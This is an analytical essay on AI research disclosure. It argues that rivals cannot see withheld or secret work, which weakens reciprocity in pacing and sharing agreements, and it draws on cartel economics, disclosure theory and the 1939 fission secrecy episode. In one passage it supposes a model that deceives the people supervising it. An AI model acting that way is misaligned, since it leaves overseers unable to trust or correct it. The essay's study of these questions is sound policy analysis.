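# Why publishing AI research is visible and withholding it is not, and what that does to reciprocity

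## What can be seen when AI research is published, withheld or done in secret

Laboratories publish some of their artificial intelligence (AI) research and withhold the rest. Anyone, including a competitor, can read a published result. When a laboratory withholds a result, for whatever reason, competitors usually have nothing to look at. This matters for cooperation because many proposals for making AI safer ask rivals to hold back together. Such arrangements often rest on reciprocity, in which each party keeps the agreement only as long as it sees the others keep it.

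A laboratory could find a way to train a model to break into computer networks at a tenth of the former cost, and tell no one. A rival would still see the laboratory's papers, products, job advertisements and employees' posts online, but none of these has to change when the discovery is made. The experiments may also go undetected. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a paper on how governments could check compliance with limits on AI research, cites an analysis by Barnett of the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took less computing capacity than eight H100s, the Nvidia chips common in AI data centres, an amount Scher calls "effectively undetectable". Testing whether an idea still works at full scale takes much more computing, which increases the risk of detection.

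The rival would see the same thing in any of four situations:

1. The laboratory has no result.
2. The laboratory has a result and has not yet written it up.
3. The laboratory has a result and withholds it for safety, because publication could help someone do harm.
4. The laboratory has a result and withholds it for advantage, because competitors would profit from it.

The most ordinary reason for silence is that researchers are still writing up their results. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) observe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that researchers often keep results private until the paper comes out, and they regard that norm as legitimate. Weeks or months of silence are therefore weak evidence of anything else.

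Safety and advantage are harder to distinguish as motives, since either can lead a laboratory to withhold research and it may well have both at once. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists both information hazards and commercial confidentiality as grounds for limiting disclosure, and proposes a single four-level ladder of disclosure to handle them. The low-cost method for training a network intruder is dangerous in the wrong hands and also worth a lot of money. The reason a laboratory gives for withholding such work does not establish which motive it had. The Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings companies and researchers together on AI policy, includes among its problem scenarios a firm that protects its intellectual property under a release policy supposedly motivated by responsibility. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI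 research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) wanted established procedures for publication decisions so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

The absence of a published result can have more than one cause. In late 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the company's researchers to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Without this press report, outsiders could not have distinguished a laboratory that had decided not to look from one that had looked and failed, or one that had succeeded and kept the result secret.

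Two episodes at Anthropic, another leading AI company, show how publication affects what outsiders can see. In July 2026 the company published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and another on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Readers could see at once what the company had found and that, by its own account, no system in use was at risk. In November it had another result, on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The public got hints of this result before any papers came out. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague posts by employees and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* reports that a group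 of cryptographers added to the speculation by putting up a placeholder link for a "forthcoming statement".

By then some people feared that AI companies had a discovery that would make modern cryptography useless. Anthropic published on 30 November, and the fears proved unfounded. Three independent researchers told NPR, for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that the attack was completely impractical. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written three days before publication that deployed systems faced no imminent danger, but readers without access to the papers had to take his word for it. Outsiders knew that a result existed and still badly overestimated it. They also disagreed about the silence. Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government, which is equally consistent with caution about safety and with ordinary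 checking before publication. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, saw "little reason to keep it secret for so long", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*.

### Three kinds of agreement

Whether a laboratory that does not publish is cheating depends on what it has promised. Under a restraint agreement, explicit or tacit, the parties do not publish certain results. Under a sharing agreement, they disclose certain results, such as safety findings, to one another. Under a pacing agreement, they slow down or forgo certain research or training. A party defects when it breaks an agreement that the others keep.

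If the laboratory with the cheap training method promised not to publish such methods, it has kept its agreement. If it promised to share findings about dangerous capabilities, it is in breach for as long as it stays silent. If it promised not to work on such methods at all, it has been in breach since its first experiment. Its rival cannot tell these three cases apart from outside.

| Agreement | What defection consists of | Do outsiders see the defection? | What outsiders cannot see |
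|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Publishing a result that the parties agreed to keep back | Yes | Whether a silent party has the result, and whether it uses the result in private |
| Sharing | Keeping back a result that the party owes the others | No; it looks like having nothing to share | Whether a party has disclosed everything |
| Pacing | Doing the forbidden research or training, or doing it too fast | Usually not, unless the party publishes or works on a large scale | Whether a quiet party has really stopped or slowed down |

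A party to a sharing or pacing agreement would generally cheat by keeping its work secret. A party can break a restraint agreement only by publishing, which is a public act, so the other parties don't need inspectors to notice that the result is out. They may have trouble finding out who was responsible if it appears anonymously or through a leak, and a researcher who never joined the agreement may discover the same thing independently and publish it.

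Parties to an agreement not to publish cannot see whether the others are complying. A party that withholds a result looks the same as one that never had it, so its restraint earns no trust unless it finds a way to make that restraint known. The others also cannot see how it uses the result privately. A laboratory could train its next model with a cheap method it had agreed not to publish. That would not break its promise, and it could put the laboratory well ahead of partners who had also published nothing but had no such method. The partners could ban private use as well, but the result would be close to a pacing agreement and just as hard to check.

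*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who said that the companies were using unreleased models internally that were more powerful than the ones on sale. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (also quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*). The sources may have exaggerated or had incomplete information, and outsiders have little evidence to check their claims against.

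Pacing agreements have lately attracted the most public support. In July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that by September Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both agreed that development needed to slow, though its headline added that putting this into practice was harder. In early December Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks. A rival that wanted to delay its own training in return would first have to decide how far it believed him.

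Some violators are easier to detect than others. Scher points out that people who defy a ban for ideological reasons may publish their findings or hold events, and anyone monitoring public research could then find them. The hardest cases in his analysis are secret data centres that inspectors do not know about. A pacing agreement that covers only very large training runs is easier to check than one that covers small experiments.

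### Publication cannot be undone

Seeing a breach is less reassuring because the other parties cannot reverse it. Once a laboratory publishes the recipe for the cheap method, readers copy it, and no later penalty can undo that. The threat of a penalty can deter the next publication, or the first one if the threat is credible in advance. Retaliation in kind is also an awkward penalty, because a partner that publishes a dangerous result in response harms the public as well as the defector.

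Breaches of the other agreements can be repaired more fully. A laboratory that withheld a safety finding can still share it late, and the others get some of the benefit. A laboratory that started a forbidden training run can stop it and delete the model, although its researchers will remember what they learned.

Partial or gradual release offers some protection, but it can fail early. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and planned to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. The Partnership on AI's scenarios include a subtler failure, in which an organisation misjudges which parts of its work are safe to publish and a student reconstructs the whole system from those parts.

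The harm from an irreversible publication depends on who could have found the result anyway. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication most helps actors who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. If there are few such actors, publication does little harm. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and want a researcher to ask what decision she would like the whole field to make. This is sound advice for a field that coordinates, but it is demanding for a researcher who cannot see whether others are following it.

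### How publication became a question in AI

The debate over these norms in AI goes back to the language model GPT-2. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced that it had trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote coherent paragraphs, and that it would not release the full model for fear of misuse. It released a much smaller version and described the decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, a procedure it called staged release.

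Many prominent researchers objected, including Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way of creating hype. People have therefore suspected that safety talk covers other motives for as long as labs have withheld models on safety grounds. But because OpenAI announced that it was withholding the model, outsiders at least knew that it existed, how large it was and the reason the company gave. That is much more than the rival knows in the case of the cheap training method.

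The months of GPT-2's staged release came close to a tacit agreement on restraint. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and none had publicly released a full-size version. Two master's students at Brown University then published their own, partly to show how easy it was, and anyone could see that they had. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers, which the public knows because he wrote about it.

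OpenAI had trouble finding out who else was withholding similar work. Solaiman and colleagues report that they were "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts", and that before the announcement they did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would build something similar. The conversations were difficult because they required candor about proprietary systems, and it was often unclear whom to approach. OpenAI had these problems even though the field was small and fairly friendly and it had already described its model in public.

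When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate such models without a release. It is hard to tell from that record whether the nine-month delay prevented any harm. A year before GPT-2, the company had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing and make sharing safety research more important. Leading laboratories now publish less about their methods, and what their rivals can infer from the silence matters more as the stakes have risen.

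There are four main views on what secrecy means for cooperation. The first is that hidden withholding makes reciprocity unenforceable, because a party cannot respond to a breach it does not detect, a problem formalized in the mathematics of repeated games. The second is that secret research leaves traces that outsiders can interpret if they know where to look. The third is that cryptography and trusted inspection might let a laboratory prove that it is withholding a result without revealing the result. The fourth is that cooperation does not require full visibility, since parties may see enough to act on, or may have reasons to hold back that do not depend on watching each other.

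## The view that hidden withholding makes reciprocity unenforceable

To practise reciprocity, a party has to know when its partner has stopped keeping the agreement. The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in 1985 that reciprocity works between states when governments can identify a defector, aim their retaliation at it, and have enough reason to carry it out. On the pessimistic view, the first condition is not met in AI research. If a laboratory secretly continues work it promised to stop, its partner has nothing to react to. Both parties know this when they sign the agreement, so neither has much reason to keep it.

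The objection applies to pacing and sharing agreements, but largely not to agreements not to publish, because breaches of those are public. When physicists tried in 1939 to keep results on uranium fission out of the journals, everyone could see that a Paris group had published.

### Secret price cuts

Economists studied this problem in cartels, which are groups of rivals with an agreement that no court will enforce. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, began by observing that a member who can secretly break the agreement earns more than one who keeps it. For example, a seller might offer a large customer a private discount. The other sellers see only that they have lost a customer, which also happens for ordinary reasons, and they have to decide whether a rival is cheating.

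*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to playing a game with a die that may be loaded. A player who loses 20 of 50 rounds, when 15 losses would be expected by chance, may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 of 1,000, the same rate, is almost certainly facing a loaded die. Stigler calculated that with two sellers and customers who normally return 95% of the time, a cheater could raise its sales by 6.9% in a market of 20 buyers before its rival concluded that it was cheating, but by only 1.5% in a market of 400.

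A laboratory watching a rival is like the player with few rounds, because leading companies release only a handful of major models a year, and each release has many possible explanations. Secret research is also easier to hide than a secret discount. A price-cutter must tell his customers, while a laboratory that continues forbidden research has to tell only the staff who do it. Stigler calculated that if a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any single discount, it has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one when the cheater makes 100 of them, and is nearly certain to hear of one at 1,000.

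*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel that can never be sure whether a member is cheating. Demand varies at random, and firms can observe the market price but not demand or their rivals' output. A low price could therefore mean either weak demand or a member producing more than agreed. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before resuming the agreement.

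If the firms choose the trigger and the length of the price war well, none of them ever cheats. Price wars break out anyway, because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. The firms can work out that nobody cheated, but they still have to fight the price war, because cheating would become profitable if they let low prices go unpunished. Green and Porter illustrate this with a cartel that has a 2.5% chance each week of starting a ten-week price war, figures close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. Such a cartel spends about a fifth of its time in price wars even though no member cheats.

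### A pacing agreement in numbers

Suppose two laboratories agree to stop a line of research. While both comply, each gets a payoff of 3 a month, in arbitrary units. If one secretly continues while the other complies, it gets 5 a month and its partner gets less than 1, though the partner's exact figure does not affect the calculation. If the agreement collapses, both race and each gets 1 a month from then on.

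Each laboratory values a payoff next month at d times the same payoff today, where d is the discount factor. At d = 0.95, a payoff a year away counts for 54% as much as the same payoff today. Each month, an indicator raises an alarm with probability q (the detection rate) if one laboratory is defecting and with probability f (the false-alarm rate) if both are complying. Both laboratories see the alarm, and it ends the agreement permanently.

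A laboratory can always have the collapse payoff of 1, so only what it earns above that matters. A complier earns 2 extra each month for as long as the agreement lasts. The agreement survives a month of compliance with probability 1 − f, so each month's extra payoff is worth d(1 − f) times the one before. A secret defector earns 4 extra, and the agreement survives with probability 1 − q. Summing the two geometric series gives:

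- Complying is worth 2 / (1 − d(1 − f)).
- Defecting is worth 4 / (1 − d(1 − q)).

Complying pays if the first value is at least as large as the second. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives the condition

d ≥ 1 / (1 + q − 2f), which is the same as q ≥ (1/d − 1) + 2f.

A laboratory that considers cheating for just one month faces the same condition. At d = 0.95 and with no false alarms, q must be at least about 5.3% a month. This requirement is modest, since at that rate the prospect of permanent collapse would deter a defector even though it would have a 52% chance of going a whole year without an alarm.

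False alarms make the requirement much harder to meet. Each percentage point of f adds two points to the q required. One point is needed because an alarm that would have sounded anyway doesn't deter cheating, and the other because false alarms shorten the life of the agreement, which leaves a defector with less to lose. So q must be more than twice f, however patient the parties are. An indicator that goes off 10% of the time when a rival is honest and 18% of the time when it cheats can't support this agreement.

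False alarms also reduce the agreement's value when nobody cheats. With later months discounted, it is worth an average of 1 + 2(1 − d) / (1 − d(1 − f)) a month to each party.

| False-alarm rate per month | Detection rate needed per month | Average wait for a false alarm | Worth of the agreement per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% | none occurs | 3.00 |
| 1% | 7.3% | 100 months | 2.68 |
| 2% | 9.3% | 50 months | 2.45 |
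| 5% | 15.3% | 20 months | 2.03 |
| 10% | 25.3% | 10 months | 1.69 |

All rows assume d = 0.95, and the last column also assumes that q is high enough for both parties to comply. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the parties keep only about a third of the agreement's gain over the collapse payoff.

Detection may also be certain but delayed. If the partner always finds out after n months, a defector gets 4 extra per month for n months and nothing extra afterwards, while a complier gets 2 extra per month forever. Complying is then the better choice only if d to the power n is at least one half. At d = 0.95, this holds for delays of up to 13 months. Patent applications would come too late, because most offices publish them about 18 months after filing.

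The two results are compatible. An alarm with a 5.3% monthly chance takes 19 months to arrive on average, but it deters because it sometimes arrives in the first few months, when a defector loses most. If inspectors report only once a year, the discount factor in the same formula becomes 0.95 to the power 12, or 0.54, and the inspection has to catch at least 85% of violators even if it never accuses an innocent party.

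### Which assumptions matter most

The assumption of permanent punishment has a large effect on these results and is also the least believable. After an alarm, two laboratories that have both complied would be better off resuming cooperation than racing forever, and a laboratory that expects forgiveness has less to fear from an alarm. Green and Porter answer this objection in the case of cartels by saying that every member understands why the price war is necessary. It is unclear whether company executives or heads of government would follow that logic when they believed the accused was innocent.

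The example also depends on a signal that both sides can see. Green and Porter's firms can stop and resume colluding together because they all watch the same market price. Evidence of secret research often reaches only one side, through an intelligence service or a tip from an employee. If one laboratory resumes the forbidden work because of evidence its partner cannot see, the partner may take this for an unprovoked breach and retaliate in turn. Showing the evidence would avoid the misunderstanding but could expose the source.

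The payoffs are arbitrary and affect the condition only through g, the monthly gain from cheating divided by the monthly loss from collapse. The general condition is q ≥ g(1/d − 1) + (1 + g)f, and g is 1 in the example. If the payoff from secret research were 9 instead of 5, g would be 3, and the required detection rate without false alarms would rise to 15.8%. Each percentage point of f would add four points to that rate, and certain detection would have to come within 5 months instead of 13.

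The gain from cheating, g, probably changes over time. Rotemberg and Saloner found that when demand varies, cartel members are often most tempted to break away when it is high, so the cartel has to moderate its prices in good times. A laboratory close to a breakthrough is in a similar position, because it gains most from cheating when its partners most need it to comply.

A breakthrough could also end the game before any punishment arrives. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, model two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace. In the single-round version, accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A and B are the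 payoffs for finishing first and second and x is the slower country's chance of finishing first. If this exceeds c, the shared cost of the dangers that acceleration brings, both countries accelerate even though both would prefer that neither did. (If c is larger, mutual caution can be stable without any threat of punishment, a case that belongs to the view that cooperation can do without full visibility.)

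In the repeated version, the countries can sustain a slower pace by threatening to accelerate forever if either one does. The threat works best if the decisive invention is unlikely in any given round and steady progress brings large benefits in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues assume that each country immediately sees what the other has done, and they acknowledge that punishment can work only if countries can detect a breach.

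The discount factor d in the monthly example can include the chance that the race ends suddenly. If laboratories value next month at 99% of this month, and the race has a 4% chance of ending in any month, d is about 0.95. If the chance of an ending rises to 10%, d falls to 0.89 and the required detection rate, assuming no false alarms, more than doubles to 12.2%. This calculation leaves out the prize for finishing first, which would add to the temptation to withhold.

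Reciprocity is also harder to enforce with more parties. Suppose that five laboratories join on the same terms, each has a 1% monthly false-alarm rate, and any alarm ends the agreement for everyone. The agreement then has a 4.9% chance of collapsing each month with no one at fault. Each laboratory must face a detection rate of 11.6%, compared with 7.3% when the false-alarm rate for the whole agreement is 1%. Retaliating only against the offender would help, which is why Axelrod and Keohane wanted governments to be able to aim their retaliation. But when laboratories punish faster research by speeding up their own, the innocent parties suffer too.

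### A laboratory that holds back looks like one with nothing

Reciprocity needs a way for honest parties to earn trust, as well as a way to catch cheats. The economics of disclosure offers one optimistic result and one pessimistic result about earning trust.

The optimistic result, known as unraveling, goes back to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0 and who can choose whether to show them to an employer. If only students with 3.8 or more show their grades, the employer assumes that a silent student has the average of the rest, 2.9. Every student above 2.9 then gains by showing their grades. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, and those above 2.45 show theirs too. This continues until everyone discloses, because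 the employer would assume that a silent student has the lowest grade.

If AI research worked this way, a silent laboratory would look guilty and would hurry to show what it had. This result holds only if disclosure is truthful and costs nothing, and the audience knows the silent party has something to disclose. Dye (1986) notes in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that most earlier theories had concluded that full disclosure is optimal when managers can make credible announcements.

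The pessimistic result comes from dropping the last requirement. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) sought to explain why managers are reluctant to release even information that would not affect their firms' future earnings. In his model, which Jung and Kwon (1988) developed further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, a manager may have no information, and one who has none cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for uninformed.

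Let p be the probability that a party has nothing to disclose. Parties with news better than some threshold T disclose it and the others stay silent. At the threshold a party is indifferent, so T must equal the audience's average estimate of everyone who is silent:

T = [p × m + (1 − p) × F(T) × L(T)] / [p + (1 − p) × F(T)]

Here m is the average over all parties, F(T) is the share of informed parties below the threshold, and L(T) is the average among informed parties below it. In the grades example, if half the students have no transcript, the threshold is 2.83. Students with grades below that keep quiet, and the employer credits them with 2.83 when their true average is about 2.41. Even if only one student in ten lacks a transcript, students below 2.48 can still hide their grades.

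A laboratory that has agreed to share its safety findings with partners may discover that its model deceives the people who supervise it. If it says nothing, its partners cannot tell it from a laboratory that never ran the test. This also harms a laboratory with nothing to report, because its partners rate it lower than it deserves and it cannot correct them.

Under a restraint agreement, the hidden news is an achievement and the party hides it on purpose, so the models do not carry over directly. But uncertainty about who has what does the same damage. Suppose a rival thinks a laboratory is equally likely to be the kind that withholds dangerous results or the kind that publishes them, and that the laboratory has a 5% chance of having such a result in any month. The rival's estimate that the laboratory is the restrained kind should rise from 50% to about 51% after a month of silence and,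 if the months are independent, to 65% after a year. Restraint therefore builds trust, but slowly, and even more slowly for a laboratory that outsiders think is unlikely to discover anything dangerous.

Withholding sometimes becomes evident afterwards. Jung and Kwon describe the case in which investors learn bad news from another source and management then releases information, which it must already have had, showing that things are less bad than feared. Anthropic's publication of its lattice cryptography result, after hints had caused alarm, followed a similar pattern. But withholding comes to light this way only when silence would hurt the withholder more than disclosure. A laboratory whose hidden result is worse than people fear has good reason to stay quiet.

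### Safety as a cover for advantage

Reciprocity is also harder to enforce if laboratories use safety as an excuse to withhold research, as some suspect. Dye defines proprietary information as information whose release could change a firm's future earnings. Most new methods for building more capable AI fit that definition, including the dangerous ones. A company can easily cite safety as its reason for withholding them, and outsiders cannot test that reason without seeing the result.

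This makes a sharing agreement hard to draft, because it needs an exemption for findings too dangerous to share, and any party can claim that exemption for a finding it would rather keep. Suppose the agreement has the payoffs of the earlier example, with a detection rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, which is just enough for it to hold. If the parties accept a safety excuse for one alarm in five, whether or not the accused party is guilty, the rates fall to 8% and 1.6%. The agreement then fails, because it would need a detection rate of about 8.5% to hold. Refusing all excuses would keep the detection rate at 10% but would punish laboratories that had withheld something for good reason.

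The argument shows that laboratories have an incentive to misuse safety as an excuse for withholding research, but it does not show that they do so. A laboratory's safety reason can be true even if it also has other motives, but those motives mean that a partner gains little from hearing the reason unless a third party can check it.

One partial remedy is to record withholding without revealing the content. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends a record of papers that reviewers rejected because of their risks, with details such as each paper's subfield and institution. It also recommends that researchers publish their expected results before starting a project. The institute wanted to encourage reflection and fair review, but the second proposal would also help with monitoring. If a laboratory announces a project and then publishes nothing,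 outsiders know that it probably has a result. In Dye's model, p falls and silence hurts the laboratory more. A company planning to break an agreement would avoid both measures by never submitting the paper or announcing the project.

### Fewer papers, less to watch

Withholding papers can also make other agreements harder to monitor. A paper shows which problem a laboratory is working on, who is doing the work and often how much computing it took, so rivals who read it for its content also learn where the laboratory stands. Shevlane and Dafoe list "better monitoring of scientific investments" among the benefits of publication that lie outside security. They do not develop the point or apply it to rival laboratories, though the application is straightforward.

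Suppose the two laboratories have a pacing agreement with a detection rate of 8% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The agreement holds because it needs a detection rate of at least 7.3%. The laboratories then agree, for good safety reasons, to stop publishing in the same field. If a quarter of the alarms had come from reading papers, the detection rate drops to 6% and the pacing agreement no longer holds. Ending publication protects the public from misuse of the papers, but it also makes secret research more attractive to both laboratories.

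False alarms could also increase. While everyone publishes, a gap in a laboratory's output is unusual, and its partners can ask about it. When nobody publishes, they have to judge from weaker signs such as rumours and job advertisements. The loss would be smaller if a would-be defector kept its forbidden work out of its papers anyway, because the papers would then contain mainly indirect signs of that work, such as an idea that must have come from forbidden experiments. As far as the public record shows, nobody has measured for this purpose how much rivals learn from one another's papers, so the quarter in the example is only a guess.

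### Milder punishments and repeated contact

Critics of this view reply that real parties rarely punish forever. They suspend cooperation for a while and then resume it, as Green and Porter's firms do, and a false alarm then does limited harm. The monthly example can test this reply. Let an alarm suspend the agreement for k months, during which each laboratory gets 1, after which they start again. The condition for compliance becomes

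q ≥ 2f + (1/d − 1) / (1 − d^k),

where d^k is d to the power k. The table shows the result for d = 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 2%.

| Suspension after an alarm | Detection rate needed per month | Worth of the agreement per month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 23.9% | 2.82 |
| 12 months | 15.5% | 2.70 |
| 24 months | 11.4% | 2.58 |
| Permanent | 9.3% | 2.45 |

Milder punishment preserves more of the agreement's value but requires better detection. With a detection rate of 20%, a suspension of 8 months would be enough to deter cheating. At 10% the parties would need 41 months, and at 8% even permanently ending the agreement would not be enough. Milder punishment therefore helps parties whose indicators are sensitive but prone to false alarms. On the pessimistic view, the main difficulty with hidden research is that detection rates are low, and in that case a shorter punishment weakens deterrence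 further. Even with milder punishment, q must still exceed twice f.

The reply is also weaker for research than for pricing. After a price war, firms can return to the old price and be roughly where they were. Two laboratories that have raced for a year have learned new things and done some of the research they agreed to avoid. If they suspend their agreement for long enough to deter cheating, there may be little of it left to resume.

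Repeated contact does more for cooperation when the parties have other dealings with each other. Suppose that each laboratory also gains 2 a month from some separate cooperation, such as pooling information about cyberattacks, and would lose it if the pacing agreement collapsed. Cheating still gains a laboratory 2 a month, but it now loses 4 a month if the agreement collapses, so g falls to 0.5. With permanent collapse and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the required detection rate drops from 9.3% to 5.6%. But every false alarm now ends the separate cooperation too, and if that cooperation protects the public, the public is harmed as well.

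Reputation may help too. Smith notes that the standard disclosure models cannot explain how often managers volunteer bad news, and he cites a statistical study of company forecasts by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma. Managers may want to be known as forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. A laboratory that expects to deal with the same partners for years could also gain by reporting an embarrassing finding. A manager who hides bad news risks exposure when shareholders eventually see the company's earnings. But a secret training method may never come out, so partners have less evidence for judging whether a laboratory is candid.

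Stigler's more modest suggestion was that cartels with weak enforcement could set their prices only a little above the competitive level, so that cheating gains little, or confine the agreement to areas where they can enforce it. In the monthly example, a shallower pacing agreement might yield 2 for compliance and 2.5 for secret defection, with collapse still at 1. This again makes g equal to 0.5, and a detection rate of 5.6% is enough, compared with 9.3% for the ambitious agreement. However, the shallower agreement is worth at most 2 a month instead of 3. A pacing agreement that covers only the largest training runs follows Stigler's second suggestion, but it leaves laboratories free to make discoveries in small experiments.

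## The view that secret research leaves traces that outsiders can read

In the monthly example, a detection rate just over 5% could sustain a pacing agreement if there were no false alarms. People who think reciprocity can survive secrecy argue that ordinary observation may achieve that rate. Research takes staff, equipment and money, and scientists who normally publish leave a gap when they stop. In 1942 a Soviet physicist concluded from missing journal articles that other countries were secretly working on an atomic bomb. In November 2026 outsiders correctly concluded that an AI laboratory had an unpublished result in cryptography, though many of them were badly wrong about what it was.

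### When silence is informative

Suppose an outsider believes that a group has a certain result with probability p, and that a group with such a result would withhold it with probability w. The group publishes nothing. Either it has the result and is withholding it, which has probability pw, or it has no result, which has probability 1 − p. The chance that it is hiding a result is therefore

pw / (pw + 1 − p).

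With w = 0.3, this is about 7% when p = 0.2 and about 55% when p = 0.8.

| Chance that the group has the result (p) | Chance that it is hiding one, if w = 0.3 | Chance that it is hiding one, if w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 5% |
| 20% | 7% | 18% |
| 50% | 23% | 47% |
| 80% | 55% | 78% |
| 95% | 85% | 94% |

Outsiders can learn something from a research group's silence only if they already expected a result, for instance because of the group's earlier work or a rival's progress in the same field. Discoveries that nobody expected are therefore the easiest to hide.

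Silence also never makes it more likely that the group has the result. If w = 0.3, an outsider who was 80% confident that the group has it drops to 55%, because some groups with a result would have published it. If the group always withholds such results, w is 1 and the formula reduces to p, so the outsider learns nothing from silence. A laboratory's partners are in this position when the laboratory fully complies with a restraint agreement.

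The formula assumes that a group that wants to publish does so at once. Suppose half of the groups that intend to publish are still writing up their results. With p = 0.8 and w = 0.3, the chance that a silent group is deliberately withholding a result falls from 55% to 33%, and the chance that it is still writing one up is 39%.

### The fission papers

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that strikes an atom releases more neutrons, which strike more atoms. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When he heard in early 1939 that German chemists had split uranium, he saw that uranium might make the reaction possible. On 2 February he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the leading nuclear physicist in Paris, warning that the reaction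 might lead to bombs and raising the possibility of not publishing.

In March, Szilard and Walter Zinn at Columbia University found that splitting uranium does release extra neutrons, as did Enrico Fermi's group, also at Columbia. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to hold them. Victor Weisskopf, an ally of Szilard's, then cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would go on submitting papers, but the journals would not print them. The journals would record the date each paper arrived, to protect its author's claim to have been first.

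Joliot-Curie's group had already published its first evidence of extra neutrons in *Nature* that month. The group replied that the proposal was reasonable but had come too late, since an American news service had reported related work in Washington. The Columbia groups gave up and let their papers appear. On 22 April Joliot-Curie's group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons for each split atom, far more than a chain reaction needs. By the end of the month German scientists had written to their government about uranium, and officials in Berlin had held a meeting on it.

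Joliot-Curie broke no promise by publishing, because he had never agreed to withhold his results. His refusal was enough to end everyone else's restraint, and Szilard could do nothing about it once the paper was out.

Szilard had more success after the war in Europe began. In 1940 he held back his own paper on chain reactions in uranium and graphite, and persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons. German physicists who measured graphite in 1941 found much higher absorption, probably because their sample was impure, and the German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's figure would have exposed the error, though historians disagree about how much the German measurement influenced the choice of heavy water.

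American journals were still printing some sensitive work. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a paper on element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British physicists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, helped set up a committee to which editors sent papers on fission before printing them. Authors complied voluntarily, and fission research largely disappeared from American journals.

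In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* their discovery that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. In early 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing on fission by anyone. The best-known nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on it. He concluded that fission research had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union resume its own.

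Flerov could infer secrecy from the silence because physicists had published around a hundred papers on fission in 1939, so laboratories were likely to have more results to publish. He was also looking at many laboratories. Suppose ten laboratories each have an 80% chance of finding something publishable in a year, and each would independently withhold it with probability 0.3. Each then has a 44% chance of staying silent, and the chance that all ten stay silent is about 1 in 3,700. A reader who began with a 1% suspicion of coordinated secrecy would be about 97% sure of it after a year in which none of them published.

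That calculation does not consider that many American and British physicists had moved to radar and other war work, which would also explain the missing papers. Flerov guessed right, but he could not have known from the missing papers alone whether physicists had hidden their work on fission or dropped it.

### How much Flerov's letter mattered

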